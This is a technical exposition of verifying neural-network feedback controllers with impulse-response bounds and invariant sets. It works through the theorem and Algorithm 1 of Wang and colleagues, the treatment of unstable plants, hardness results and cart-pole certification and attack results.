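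Control engineers often reduce $\mathrm{abs}(\Phi)$ to its largest row sum, the peak-to-peak gain, which limits how large an output can get for an input of given size. In *Robust peak-to-peak gain analysis using integral quadratic constraints*, Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2022) compute upper bounds on this gain for uncertain linear systems. One use is for safety limits that must hold at every instant. Wang and colleagues instead keep a separate limit for each component.

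Haimovich and Seron (2012), in *Bounds and Invariant Sets for a Class of Switching Systems*, had already argued for separate limits on each component in continuous time, because a single norm discards the different bounds on different components and may need careful scaling when the components differ greatly in size. Their method also lets the bound on the perturbation depend on the region the state occupies. They can therefore treat a nonlinear system as a linear one plus a remainder, and bound the remainder by its largest value over the region. Wang and colleagues use the output bound of a neural network in the same way.

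### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs four vectors of limits, $\bar y$, $\bar u$, $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\delta$, that satisfy three conditions.

1. Policy output bound: $|\pi(y)| \le \bar u$ for all $|y| \le \bar y$.
2. Uncertainty bound: if $|\alpha[k]| \le \bar\alpha$ for $k = 0, \dots, t$, then $|\delta[t]| \le \bar\delta$.
3. Feedback condition:

$$\mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{yw})\,\bar w + \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{yu})\,\bar u + \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{y\delta})\,\bar\delta \;\le\; \bar y,$$
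$$\mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{\alpha w})\,\bar w + \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{\alpha u})\,\bar u + \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{\alpha\delta})\,\bar\delta \;\le\; \bar\alpha.$$

If they hold, then $|y[t]| \le \bar y$, $|u[t]| \le \bar u$, $|\alpha[t]| \le \bar\alpha$ and $|\delta[t]| \le \bar\delta$ at every time $t \ge 0$ and for every allowed perturbation. The state satisfies $|x[t]| \le \bar x$, where

$$\bar x = \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{xw})\,\bar w + \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{xu})\,\bar u + \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{x\delta})\,\bar\delta.$$

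The loop meets the user's requirements if $\bar x$, $\bar y$ and $\bar u$ lie within the limits the user has set.

The proof is by induction on time. At $t = 0$ the state is zero, so $y[0] = D_w w[0]$. The matrix $D_w$ is the first term of $\Phi_{yw}$, so $|y[0]| \le \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{yw})\,\bar w \le \bar y$. Condition 1 then gives $|u[0]| \le \bar u$. The matrices in $\alpha[0] = D_{\alpha u}u[0] + D_{\alpha w}w[0]$ are the first terms of $\Phi_{\alpha u}$ and $\Phi_{\alpha w}$, so the second line of condition 3 gives $|\alpha[0]| \le \bar\alpha$. Condition 2 then gives $|\delta[0]| \le \bar\delta$.

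Now suppose that all four bounds hold at every time before $T$. The measurement $y[T]$ depends on perturbations up to time $T$, but only on actions and modelling errors up to time $T-1$. Therefore

$$|y[T]| \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{T} |\Phi_{yw}[k]|\,\bar w + \sum_{k=1}^{T} |\Phi_{yu}[k]|\,\bar u + \sum_{k=1}^{T} |\Phi_{y\delta}[k]|\,\bar\delta \;\le\; \bar y.$$

The last step holds because each finite sum is at most the corresponding infinite sum in condition 3. Condition 1 gives $|u[T]| \le \bar u$. With this bound on the current action, the second line of condition 3 gives $|\alpha[T]| \le \bar\alpha$ in the same way. Since $\alpha$ has stayed within its limits at all times up to $T$, condition 2 gives $|\delta[T]| \le \bar\delta$. This completes the induction, and the bound on the state follows from the sum for $x[t]$.

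In their write-up, Wang and colleagues bound $\alpha[T]$ before the action $u[T]$. The action has to be bounded first because $\alpha[T]$ can contain it, but swapping the two steps repairs the argument.

The policy appears in the proof only through condition 1, so it can be discontinuous anywhere as long as its output stays within the proven range. The drawback is that the proof treats the action as another disturbance of bounded size and ignores its direction.

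*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the same technique for networks that imitate a controller which plans ahead by optimization. It treats the difference between the network's action and the controller's as a bounded disturbance on the action, and designs the controller to withstand it, so that the safety and stability guarantees carry over to the network. If a finished policy has no reference controller, then under the theorem of Wang and colleagues the whole action has to be treated as the disturbance, rather than only the imitation error.

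### Algorithm 1

The verifier computes $\bar u$ from $\bar y$, but the feedback condition gives $\bar y$ only once $\bar u$ is known, so Wang and colleagues search for limits that are consistent with each other. Their Algorithm 1 tests a region $|y| \le y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $|\alpha| \le \alpha_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and enlarges it until the signals remain inside. It assumes that the modelling error satisfies $|\delta| \le \Gamma_\Delta\,|\alpha|$ for a known matrix $\Gamma_\Delta$ with no negative entries. In the example with the uncertain coefficient, $\Gamma_\Delta$ is 0.05.

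- Lines 1 and 2 set the inputs and outputs. The search starts from $y_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0$ and $\alpha_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0$, with an enlargement parameter $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a maximum of 200 rounds.
- Line 3 starts a new round unless the search has finished or used up its rounds.
- Line 4 calls a static verifier to bound the policy's output over $|y| \le y_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For an unstable plant, this line also chooses the linear part and bounds what remains of the policy.
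- Line 5 bounds the modelling error by $\bar\delta = \Gamma_\Delta\,\alpha_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
- Line 6 computes the impulse responses, which change if the linear part has changed.
- Line 7 multiplies their absolute sums by $\bar w$, the action bound and $\bar\delta$ to get $\bar x$, $\bar y$ and $\bar\alpha$.
- Lines 8 and 9 stop with a failure if $\bar x$, $\bar y$ or $\bar u$ exceeds the user's limits.
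- Lines 10 and 11 stop with success if $\bar y \le y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\bar\alpha \le \alpha_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
- Lines 12 to 15 otherwise set $y_{\mathrm{ref}} = (1+\epsilon)\,\bar y$ and $\alpha_{\mathrm{ref}} = (1+\epsilon)\,\bar\alpha$ and go back to line 3.
- Line 16 returns the verdict and the bounds.

As an example, suppose the plant is $x[t+1] = 0.5\,x[t] + u[t] + w[t]$ with $y = x$, $|w| \le 0.3$ and no modelling error, and the policy is $u = -0.25\,\mathrm{sign}(y)$, which jumps at zero. The impulse response is $1, 0.5, 0.25, \dots$ for both $u$ and $w$, so the absolute sum is 2 for each.

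| Round | $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $\bar u$ | $\bar y = 2(0.3 + \bar u)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | enlarge |
| 2 | 0.6000006 | 0.25 | 1.1 | enlarge |
| 3 | 1.1000011 | 0.25 | 1.1 | success |

The first region is the single point $y = 0$, where the policy outputs zero. The second contains the jump, which raises $\bar u$ to 0.25 and has no other effect on the search. With the uncertain coefficient included, the limit would satisfy $\bar y = 2(0.3 + 0.25 + 0.05\,\bar y)$, which gives about 1.22 instead of 1.1.

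### What success and failure mean

If the search succeeds, the tested limits satisfy all three conditions, so the bounds hold forever. The values of $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ from line 7 are also valid, because they add up the effects of inputs that the theorem bounds.

If the search stops because a bound exceeds the user's limits, trying larger regions usually won't help. Suppose that the linear part stays fixed, that the verifier's bounds never shrink when the region grows, and that some limits $(y^*, \alpha^*)$ satisfy the conditions with a margin of one part in a million. The search starts at zero, below these limits. Whenever the tested limits lie below $(y^*, \alpha^*)$, so do the next ones, because a smaller region never gives larger bounds on any signal. The search therefore never exceeds $(y^*, \alpha^*)$, and if its $\bar x$ is already too large, so is the $\bar x$ of every certificate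 of this form.

*A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (Trodden, 2015) describes a similar iteration for linear systems without a neural network. The designer chooses the directions of the set's faces. The iteration starts with all the faces at distance zero and converges to the smallest invariant set with faces in those directions.

The search can fail even when the loop is safe. If the user's limit in the example were 1, the search would stop in round 2 because 1.1 is too large, although the actual state never exceeds 0.55 in magnitude. For a positive state up to 0.55, $0.5x - 0.25$ lies between $-0.25$ and $0.025$. The perturbation widens this range to $[-0.55, 0.325]$, and negative states give its mirror image.

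The search can fail even for an ideal controller. The policy $u = -0.5\,y$ cancels the plant's own motion, so the state always equals the last perturbation and stays within 0.3. But the output bound over $|y| \le y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $\bar u = 0.5\,y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which gives $\bar y = 0.6 + y_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This exceeds $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the search fails for every choice of $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy $u = +0.5\,y$ has the same output bound but turns the loop into $x[t+1] = x[t] + w[t]$, which a constant perturbation drives to infinity. Any certificate that uses only the size of the action must therefore reject both policies.

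For the same reason, $\bar x$ is never smaller than $\mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{xw})\,\bar w$, the bound for the plant with no controller. Applied directly to a stable plant, the theorem can bound the harm a policy does, but it cannot prove that the policy helps. Moving a linear part of the policy into the plant restores information about the direction of the action.

The search can also run out of rounds. Let the policy be $u = 0.475\,y$, so that $\bar y = 0.6 + 0.95\,y_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The bounds rise towards 12 without reaching it, and their growth becomes slow enough to pass the test on line 10 only after about 210 rounds, which is over the maximum. Testing $y_{\mathrm{ref}} = 13$ directly would succeed, because $0.6 + 0.95 \times 13 = 12.95$, which is below 13. The bound of 12 is exact for this policy, since the closed loop is $x[t+1] = 0.975\,x[t] + w[t]$. For $u = -0.475\,y$ the certificate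 would again give 12, although the state stays within about 0.31.

Without the factor $1 + 10^{-6}$, a search like this would never end in exact arithmetic, because each $\bar y$ would be slightly larger than the last. A quantized policy often doesn't need this factor, because once the region stops reaching new output levels, $\bar u$ stops changing and the bounds settle.

### A box that is not invariant

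Wang and colleagues describe the set of all $(y, u, \alpha, \delta)$ within the four limits as positively invariant. Positive invariance requires that signals starting anywhere in the set never leave it, but their proof shows this only for signals starting from a zero state. A plant with no control action is an example where the two conditions differ.

Let $A$ be a rotation by 45° that also shrinks every vector by a factor of 0.9, and let the perturbation push only the second state:

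$$x[t+1] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.636 & -0.636 \\ 0.636 & 0.636 \end{pmatrix} x[t] + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} w[t], \qquad |w| \le 1, \qquad y = x, \qquad u = 0.$$

The effect of one pulse on the first state has successive sizes $0, 0.636, 0.81, 0.515, 0$ and so on, which add up to 5.70. The sizes for the second state add up to 6.26. The three conditions hold with $\bar y = \bar x = (5.70, 6.26)$.

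From the corner $(5.70, -6.26)$ of the box $|x| \le \bar x$, the first state moves to $0.636 \times (5.70 + 6.26) \approx 7.61$, well outside the box, even with no perturbation.

No other box with sides parallel to the axes would work either. If it extended to $\pm a$ and $\pm b$, invariance would require

$$0.636\,(a+b) \le a \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.636\,(a+b) + 1 \le b.$$

Adding the two gives $1.27\,(a+b) + 1 \le a+b$, which is impossible for positive $a$ and $b$.

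The theorem still holds, because the plant cannot reach that corner from zero. At the corner, $x_1 - x_2$ is 11.96, but from zero no perturbation sequence can raise it above 8.96, because the perturbations that make $x_1$ large and positive don't also make $x_2$ large and negative.

### The reachable set is invariant

The theorem nevertheless provides an invariant set of states. The following derivation is not in the 2019 paper, but combines the paper's three conditions with a standard construction for linear systems. The derivation assumes that the uncertainty bound is memoryless, meaning that $|\alpha[t]| \le \bar\alpha$ at one time implies $|\delta[t]| \le \bar\delta$ at that time, whatever happened before.

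Collect everything that the bounded inputs can add to the state in one step:

$$V = \{\,B u + B_w w + B_\delta \delta \;:\; |u| \le \bar u,\; |w| \le \bar w,\; |\delta| \le \bar\delta\,\}.$$

Let $R$ be the set of states that the linear plant can reach from zero in any number of steps, if each step adds some element of $V$. The inputs can take any values within their limits, whether or not the policy would choose them.

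For the plant with free inputs, $R$ is invariant by construction. If a state $x$ is reachable in $k$ steps and $v$ lies in $V$, then $Ax + v$ is reachable in $k+1$ steps.

It remains to show that from any state in $R$, the actual policy and the actual modelling error produce inputs within these limits. Take any $x$ in $R$ and any allowed $w$. Since $x$ is a weighted sum of bounded inputs, the measurement satisfies

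$$|Cx + D_w w| \;\le\; \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{yw})\,\bar w + \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{yu})\,\bar u + \mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{y\delta})\,\bar\delta \;\le\; \bar y.$$

Condition 1 gives $|u| \le \bar u$. The second line of condition 3 then gives $|\alpha| \le \bar\alpha$, and the memoryless uncertainty bound gives $|\delta| \le \bar\delta$. The total input $Bu + B_w w + B_\delta\delta$ therefore lies in $V$, and the next state lies in $R$. So $R$ passes the one-step test for the closed loop.

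If the uncertainty block has memory, the plant's state alone does not determine what can happen next. Two loops could be in the same plant state while their blocks store different histories, one of which lies outside the limits. The theorem's bounds still hold for a loop that starts at zero, but an invariant set would have to include the block's internal state as well as the plant's.

In the rotation example, $R$ is an octagon (up to its boundary). Four turns of 45° reverse every vector, so $A^4$ is multiplication by $-0.6561$, and every pulse response lies along one of four directions. The octagon touches all four sides of the box but leaves out the corners, covering about 84% of the box's area.

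Control theorists have studied such sets for decades. For a linear system $x[t+1] = Ax[t] + w[t]$ with $w$ in a bounded set $W$, Raković, Mayne and colleagues (2005), in *Optimized Robust Control Invariant Sets for Constrained Linear Discrete-Time Systems*, define the minimal robust positively invariant set as the one contained in every closed robustly positively invariant set. They give the formula

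$$F_\infty = \mathrm{closure}\bigl(W \oplus AW \oplus A^2W \oplus \cdots\bigr),$$

where $\oplus$ forms all sums of one element from each set, and the closure adds the boundary points. They credit Kolmanovsky and Gilbert (1998), *Theory and computation of disturbance invariant sets for discrete-time linear systems*, with the result that this set exists, is unique, and is closed and bounded. Trodden states that it is the set of states reachable from the origin under the bounded disturbance. With $V$ in place of $W$, it is therefore the closure of $R$, which is invariant for the closed loop by the same argument as $R$ itself.

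Kouramas, Raković and colleagues extend the result to plants whose matrix $A$ may vary from step to step within a known range (*On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, 2005). If the plant stays stable under all such variations, the sets reachable from zero in $k$ steps again grow towards a minimal invariant set.

"Minimal" here refers to the plant with free inputs. The closed loop can have much smaller invariant sets, because its policy doesn't apply the worst action at every step. For the policy $-0.25\,\mathrm{sign}(y)$, the closure of $R$ is $[-1.1, 1.1]$, whereas $[-0.55, 0.55]$ is invariant for the closed loop.

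The box $|x| \le \bar x$ is the smallest box around $R$. Raković and colleagues use the fact that the largest value of $a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \cdots$ over all $|d_i| \le \eta$ is $\eta\,(|a_1| + |a_2| + \cdots)$. Applying this to each state gives the absolute sums in the theorem. The box therefore gives the same answer as $R$ for limits on individual states, but it is more conservative for limits on combinations of states, such as $x_1 - x_2$ in the rotation example.

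We generally cannot write down the minimal set explicitly, because the sum has infinitely many terms. Line 7 of Algorithm 1 has a milder form of the same problem. Adding only the first $s$ terms of $\mathrm{abs}(\Phi)$ gives a result that is too small, so a certificate based on it could be false.

Raković and colleagues recall a remedy from *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set* (Rakovic, Kerrigan and colleagues, 2005). If $A^sW$ fits inside $\zeta W$ for some $\zeta < 1$, then dividing the sum of the first $s$ sets by $1 - \zeta$ gives an invariant set that contains the minimal one. For the plant with coefficient 0.5 and $s = 10$, the partial sum is about 1.998 and $\zeta = 2^{-10}$, and dividing gives exactly 2. In the rotation example, $s = 4$ and $\zeta = 0.6561$ give the exact octagon.

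Because $R$ is invariant under the memoryless assumption, the bounds hold from every starting state in $R$, but not from every state in the box. A guarantee that held only from zero would have little practical use, since a real pole never starts perfectly upright and at rest. Wang and colleagues note that their method extends to other starting states. Such a start adds $A^t x[0]$ to the state at time $t$, so a simple extension is to add the largest value of $|C A^t x[0]|$ over all $t$ to the left side of the feedback condition for $y$, and the corresponding terms to the bounds on $\alpha$ and $x$.

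## Unstable plants and the linear part of the policy

A cart balancing a pole is an unstable plant, because the pole falls over without control. The theorem of Wang and colleagues does not apply directly to such a plant, because it uses a sum of the plant's responses to bounded inputs, which is infinite if the responses grow. In the plant $x[t+1] = 1.2\,x[t] + u[t] + w[t]$, a unit pulse in the action $u$ changes the state by 1 after one step, by 1.2 after two, by 1.44 after three, and so on.

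A more precise verifier would not help, because the output range does not show that the action opposes the state. The exact range of the sign policy $u = -0.5\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$ is $|u| \le 0.5$, but a policy that pushes the state away from zero just as hard has the same range, so $[-1, 1]$ failed the one-step test even with the exact range. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, remark that tools which pass only the output range to the plant in effect treat the controller as an adversary.

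### Splitting the policy

Wang and colleagues recover this information by moving a linear part of the policy into the plant. For any matrix $K_0$, write

$$\pi(y) = K_0\,y + \pi_0(y),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the residual policy. Substituting $u = K_0(Cx + D_w w) + u_0$, with $u_0 = \pi_0(y)$, into the plant gives

$$x[t+1] = (A + BK_0C)\,x[t] + B\,u_0[t] + (B_w + BK_0D_w)\,w[t] + B_\delta\,\delta[t].$$

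The equation for $y$ stays the same, and the one for $\alpha$ changes in the same way if it contains the action.

This step involves no approximation because it only rewrites the same loop. If every eigenvalue of $A + BK_0C$ has absolute value below 1, the new plant is stable and the theorem applies with $\pi_0$ in place of $\pi$. The verifier must then prove a bound $|\pi_0(y)| \le \bar u_0$ over the region. Because $K_0 y$ is continuous, the residual jumps at the same points and by the same amounts as the policy, which the theorem permits.

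The algorithm also uses the verifier to bound the full action, and compares this bound with the user's limit. Adding the bounds on the two parts would give a looser bound. For the sign policy with $K_0 = -1.2$ and $|y| \le 0.8$, the sum is $0.96 + 0.5 = 1.46$, although the action never exceeds 0.5.

### Three gains for the sign policy

With $y = x$, the new plant is $x[t+1] = (1.2 + K_0)\,x[t] + u_0[t] + w[t]$. Its absolute sum is $1/(1 - |1.2 + K_0|)$ for both inputs. The residual is $-K_0\,y - 0.5\,\mathrm{sign}(y)$.

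Take $K_0 = -1.2$. On $|y| \le c$, the residual is at most 0.5 in size just beside zero and $1.2c - 0.5$ at the edge. The absolute sum is 1, so the feedback condition is

$$\bar w + \max(0.5,\; 1.2c - 0.5) \;\le\; c.$$

These are the same two inequalities as in the earlier hand calculation, so the certificate reaches $\bar w = 1/3$ at $c = 5/6$, which is the true limit of the loop.

For $K_0 = -1$ the condition is $1.25\,(\bar w + \max(0.5,\, c - 0.5)) \le c$, and for $K_0 = -0.5$ the factor $1.25$ rises to $10/3$.

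| $K_0$ | Coefficient $1.2 + K_0$ | Absolute sum | Best $c$ | Largest certified $\bar w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1.2$ | 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| $-1$ | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.3 |
| $-0.5$ | 0.7 | 3.33 | 2 | 0.1 |

Every gain between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$ stabilizes the plant, but only those between about $-1.47$ and $-0.4$ yield a certificate. At $K_0 = -0.3$, for example, the absolute sum is 10. A residual of 0.5 could then drive the state to 5, and the residual is even larger over that wider region.

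The gain $-1.2$ gives the exact limit because it cancels the plant's own motion. The next state is then $\pi_0(x) + w$, so bounding the residual is the same as running the one-step test. Cancelling the whole motion in one step requires enough actions. A cart-pole has four states and one action, so no $K_0$ can do this for it.

With $K_0 = -1.2$ and $|w| \le 0.3$, the algorithm starts at the point $y = 0$, where the residual is zero, so the bound on $y$ becomes 0.3. The region $|y| \le 0.3$ contains the jump, which raises the residual to 0.5 and the bound to 0.8. On $|y| \le 0.8$, the residual at the edge is $0.96 - 0.5 = 0.46$, which is below 0.5, so the bound stays at 0.8. The search succeeds and returns $|y| \le 0.8$, the smallest of the invariant intervals found by hand.

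With $K_0 = -1$ and the same perturbation, the bounds are 0, 0.375, 1 and then keep growing. A certificate exists only at exactly $c = 1$, and the algorithm overshoots it because it enlarges the region by one part in a million. For $|w| \le 0.29$, the search succeeds at $c = 0.9875$.

The best gain also depends on where the perturbation enters. The new plant contains the term $BK_0D_w$ because a gain that multiplies the measurement also multiplies its error. Suppose $w$ corrupts only the sensor, so that $x[t+1] = 1.2\,x[t] + u[t]$ and $y = x + w$. The largest certifiable errors are then about 0.15, 0.17 and 0.13 for gains of $-1.2$, $-1$ and $-0.5$, respectively. The best gain is near $-0.75$, where the limit is about 0.18.

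All of these are far below what the loop can withstand. The interval $[-2.5, 2.5]$ is invariant for sensor errors up to $5/3$. A state of magnitude up to $5/3$ may be measured with the wrong sign, but it moves to a magnitude of at most $1.2 \times 5/3 + 0.5 = 2.5$. Larger states are measured with the right sign and move to at most $1.2 \times 2.5 - 0.5 = 2.5$. The certificate is weaker because it adds the worst case of $K_0 w$ to the worst case of the residual, although the two together cannot produce an action above 0.5.

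### Choosing the gain from the policy

If $\pi(0) = 0$ and the policy is differentiable at zero, Wang and colleagues suggest using its Jacobian there as $K_0$. The residual is then zero at the origin and shrinks faster than $|y|$ as $y$ approaches zero. The Jacobian also determines whether the origin is locally stable. For example, the continuous version of the sign policy outputs $-y$ up to $|y| = 0.5$ and stays at $\pm 0.5$ beyond that. Its Jacobian at zero is $-1$, and its residual is zero for $|y| \le 0.5$. The resulting certificate holds for perturbations up to 0.4, which is again the true limit.

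Unlike the sign policy, a rounded policy may have a Jacobian at zero, but that Jacobian may be useless. Rounding to the nearest level turns all small outputs into zero, so if the network's output is close to zero near the origin, the Jacobian of the rounded policy there is 0. Taking $K_0 = 0$ leaves an unstable plant unstable. This choice correctly describes the policy near the origin, since the controller does nothing until the deviation reaches the first threshold, but it does not describe the action further out.

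For these cases, and for policies whose Jacobian does not stabilize the plant, Wang and colleagues use linear bounds from a verifier such as CROWN. On the region $|y| \le y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the policy's output lies between the lower bound $K_L\,y + b_L$ and the upper bound $K_U\,y + b_U$. They use the average slope, $K_0 = (K_L + K_U)/2$, as the gain. This requires no derivative of the policy, and it describes the policy over the whole region instead of at one point.

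The same lines bound the residual, whichever $K_0$ one chooses. Subtracting $K_0 y$ throughout gives

$$(K_L - K_0)\,y + b_L \;\le\; \pi_0(y) \;\le\; (K_U - K_0)\,y + b_U,$$

and the upper line is at most $b_U + |K_U - K_0|\,y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ on the region. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, do this calculation for neural networks that model the plant. They subtract the network's Jacobian at a nominal point, and need the correction terms because the verifier's slopes generally differ from that Jacobian. With the average slope, the mismatch is half the difference between $K_U$ and $K_L$ on each side.

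For the continuous version of the sign policy on $[-1, 1]$, CROWN gave the bounding lines $-0.75\,y \pm 0.25$. They are parallel, so $K_0 = -0.75$ and the residual stays within 0.25. The plant's coefficient becomes 0.45, and the condition $(\bar w + 0.25)/0.55 \le 1$ allows $\bar w$ up to 0.3. Using the Jacobian instead allowed $\bar w$ up to 0.4, because this policy is exactly linear around zero.

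For the sign policy, the lines $K_0\,y \pm 0.5$ are valid on $[-c, c]$ for every slope from $-1/c$ to 0. The three gains in the table are the steepest valid slopes for $c = 5/6$, 1 and 2. As the region shrinks around the jump, the steepest valid slope grows without limit. On $[-0.3, 0.3]$ it is $-3.33$, which would change the plant's coefficient to $-2.13$ and make the state overshoot further at every step. The search passes through such small regions in its early rounds, so an average slope is not always usable. For unstable plants, the algorithm therefore also takes a default gain $K_d$ that is known to stabilize the plant.

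Later work extends the idea to nonlinear plants in continuous time. In *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) warn that naive bounds can easily lose the controller's stabilizing effect. They use a verifier to bound the network between two lines with a common slope $C$ and different offsets. The linear method's $A + BK_0C$ then becomes $J_x + J_u C$, where $J_x$ and $J_u$ are ranges for the plant's derivatives with respect to state and action. The plant has to be differentiable for this, but the network enters only through the two lines. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) lets the lower and upper lines have different slopes, and still lists preserving the stabilizing effect among the biggest challenges in verifying such loops.

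Although the method was meant to avoid slopes, it uses one for $K_0$. Unlike a gradient-based certificate, the theorem doesn't require $K_0$ to be a slope. It holds for every $K_0$ that stabilizes the plant. A poor choice weakens the certificate or makes the search fail, but it can't produce a false certificate, whereas an underestimated Lipschitz constant can.

### Finding a gain that stabilizes the plant

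Sometimes no suitable $K_0$ exists. Take a mass whose position is measured but whose speed is not:

$$x_1[t+1] = x_1[t] + x_2[t], \qquad x_2[t+1] = x_2[t] + u[t], \qquad y = x_1.$$

The eigenvalues of $A + BK_0C$ are $1 \pm \sqrt{K_0}$. For positive $K_0$, one eigenvalue exceeds 1; for negative $K_0$, both are complex with absolute value above 1; and for $K_0 = 0$, both equal 1. The method therefore cannot start for any policy. If the policy also receives the previous position, it can infer the speed, and a suitable gain exists. For example, $u[t] = -\tfrac{1}{3}\,y[t] + \tfrac{8}{27}\,y[t-1]$ puts all three eigenvalues of the enlarged system at $2/3$.

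For larger plants, even deciding whether a stabilizing gain exists can be hard. Wang and colleagues note that the problem can be NP-hard, citing a 1997 paper by Blondel and Tsitsiklis, but that paper proved hardness only for gains whose entries must lie in prescribed intervals. Löfberg (2026) explains in *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard* that this left the problem without intervals open, because when the controller measures the full state, the problem is NP-hard with intervals but solvable in polynomial time without them.

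Three papers in 2026 showed that the unrestricted problem is NP-hard. Löfberg encodes a puzzle about ordering elements as a plant that some gain stabilizes exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Barkai and Shames (2026), in *On the NP-Hardness of Unconstrained Static Output Feedback Stabilization*, do the same for the problem of choosing numbers that add up to a given total. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization*, start from logical formulas; ChatGPT 5.6 had earlier produced a longer proof in one attempt. The paper's result also covers discrete time, the setting here, and holds even with only one measured signal and matrix entries of moderate size. The paper also constructs plants for which a stabilizing gain exists but has too many digits for any polynomial-time algorithm to write down.

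These results limit the method less than they may seem to. In all three constructions, the gain matrix grows with the size of the encoded problem, but many controllers have only a few measurements and actions, so their gain matrices are small. If the policy measures the full state, as in Wang and colleagues' cart-pole test, standard methods find a stabilizing gain efficiently, even with sensor noise. A trained policy that balances the plant also provides candidate gains, and checking each one takes only an eigenvalue computation.

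### Rounding and other large residuals

A stabilizing gain is still not enough if the policy is far from linear. The same matrix $K_0$ is used across the whole region, so a policy that responds weakly near the origin and strongly at the edge leaves a residual in at least one of the two places. The certificate treats that residual as a disturbance that can act in the worst direction at every step.

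Rounding the action to multiples of $s$ adds at most $s/2$ to the residual, which adds at most $\mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{yu})\,s/2$ to the bound on the measurement. In the example with $K_0 = -0.75$ on $[-1, 1]$, the tolerated perturbation falls from 0.3 to $0.3 - s/2$. This is 0.25 for $s = 0.1$ and 0.05 for $s = 0.5$, where the policy can only output $-0.5$, 0 or $0.5$.

Most of the loss in the coarse case comes from the half-step rule, which assumes the worst rounding error everywhere. The actual residual of the three-level policy for $K_0 = -0.75$ never exceeds 0.3125 on $[-1, 1]$. A verifier that splits the region at the rounding thresholds can prove this, which raises the tolerated perturbation to about 0.24. Changing the gain to $-1.2$ and the interval to $|x| \le 2/3$ raises it to about 0.37. This exceeds the sign policy's limit of $1/3$ because the three-level policy can output zero when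 the state is close to the origin.

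## Cart-pole results: certified limits and attacks found

Wang and colleagues tested their method on cart-pole, a standard reinforcement learning task in which a cart balances a pole. They computed a certificate, which gives a perturbation size that the control loop can withstand, and an attack, which gives a size that pushes the loop past its limit. The loop's true tolerance lies between these two sizes.

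### The controller and its sensor error

The policy is a three-layer ReLU network with 16 neurons per hidden layer and a continuous output, the force on the cart. Wang and colleagues trained it for 2 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They noticed that many trained policies earned a perfect score over the fixed length of a training episode, but became unstable when the simulation ran for longer. They therefore changed the reward at each step to

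$$r = 2 - \frac{c(x, u)}{c(x_{\lim}, u_{\lim})},$$

where the cost $c$ is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the action, and $x_{\lim}$ and $u_{\lim}$ are the limits on them. This reward falls whenever the state or the force grows, so the policy has to hold the pole still as well as keep it from falling.

The main experiment certified a linear model of the equations of motion around the upright position, with time steps of 0.02 seconds. Without control, the tilt in this model grows by up to 8% per step, which doubles it in less than 0.2 seconds. The only perturbation is an error in the measured pole angle, and the only requirement is that the true angle stays within a given limit. The error affects the pole only through the controller, which responds to the measured angle instead of the true one.

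For each angle limit, Wang and colleagues ran Algorithm 1 in a binary search for the largest sensor error it could certify.

### A certified error of 0.07 degrees

The baseline is a certificate from traditional robust control, which describes the residual policy only by its Lipschitz constant. This baseline certifies sensor errors of up to 0.014°, and Wang and colleagues use that angle as the unit for both the sensor error (the "attack level") and the pole's deviation.

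If the pole is allowed to deviate by up to 50 units, or 0.7°, Algorithm 1 certifies an attack level of 5.3, which is about 0.07°. The baseline reaches only level 1, whatever the deviation limit, because its conditions have no solution above that level. The factor of 5.3 therefore applies only to the 50-unit limit. Below level 1, the two methods certify practically the same region. Wang and colleagues also report a fivefold improvement on the cart-pole in their 2020 version.

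The comparison favours the baseline. Wang and colleagues knew of no tool that could give a tight upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant of a residual policy, so they estimated it as the largest ratio of output change to input change among sampled pairs of inputs. This estimate can be too low but never too high, so a proven constant could only have reduced the baseline's region, and the 0.014° is not certified. The baseline's region is still smaller because a single ratio describes the residual much more loosely than a verifier's output bound does.

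An error of 0.07° is small but realistic. A 12-bit angle sensor divides the circle into 4,096 steps of 0.088°, so its rounding error is at most 0.044°, which is within the certified level. An 11-bit sensor's rounding error can be up to 0.088°, which exceeds that level. The limit of 0.7° is strict, since cart-pole tests often count the pole as fallen only at 12°.

### The worst-case perturbation

The attack uses the same impulse responses as the certificate. Let $\phi[k]$ be the change in the pole angle $k$ steps after a unit pulse in the sensor error, with the linear part $K_0$ of the policy already moved into the plant. Leaving out the residual policy, the angle at time $T$ is

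$$\theta[T] = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \phi[T-t]\,w[t].$$

The attacker wants every term to be positive and as large as possible. With $|w[t]| \le \bar w$, the best choice is

$$w[t] = \bar w\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\phi[T-t]\bigr),$$

which gives $\theta[T] = \bar w \sum_{k=0}^{T} |\phi[k]|$. The attacker thus plays the signs of the impulse response backwards in time, always at full strength.

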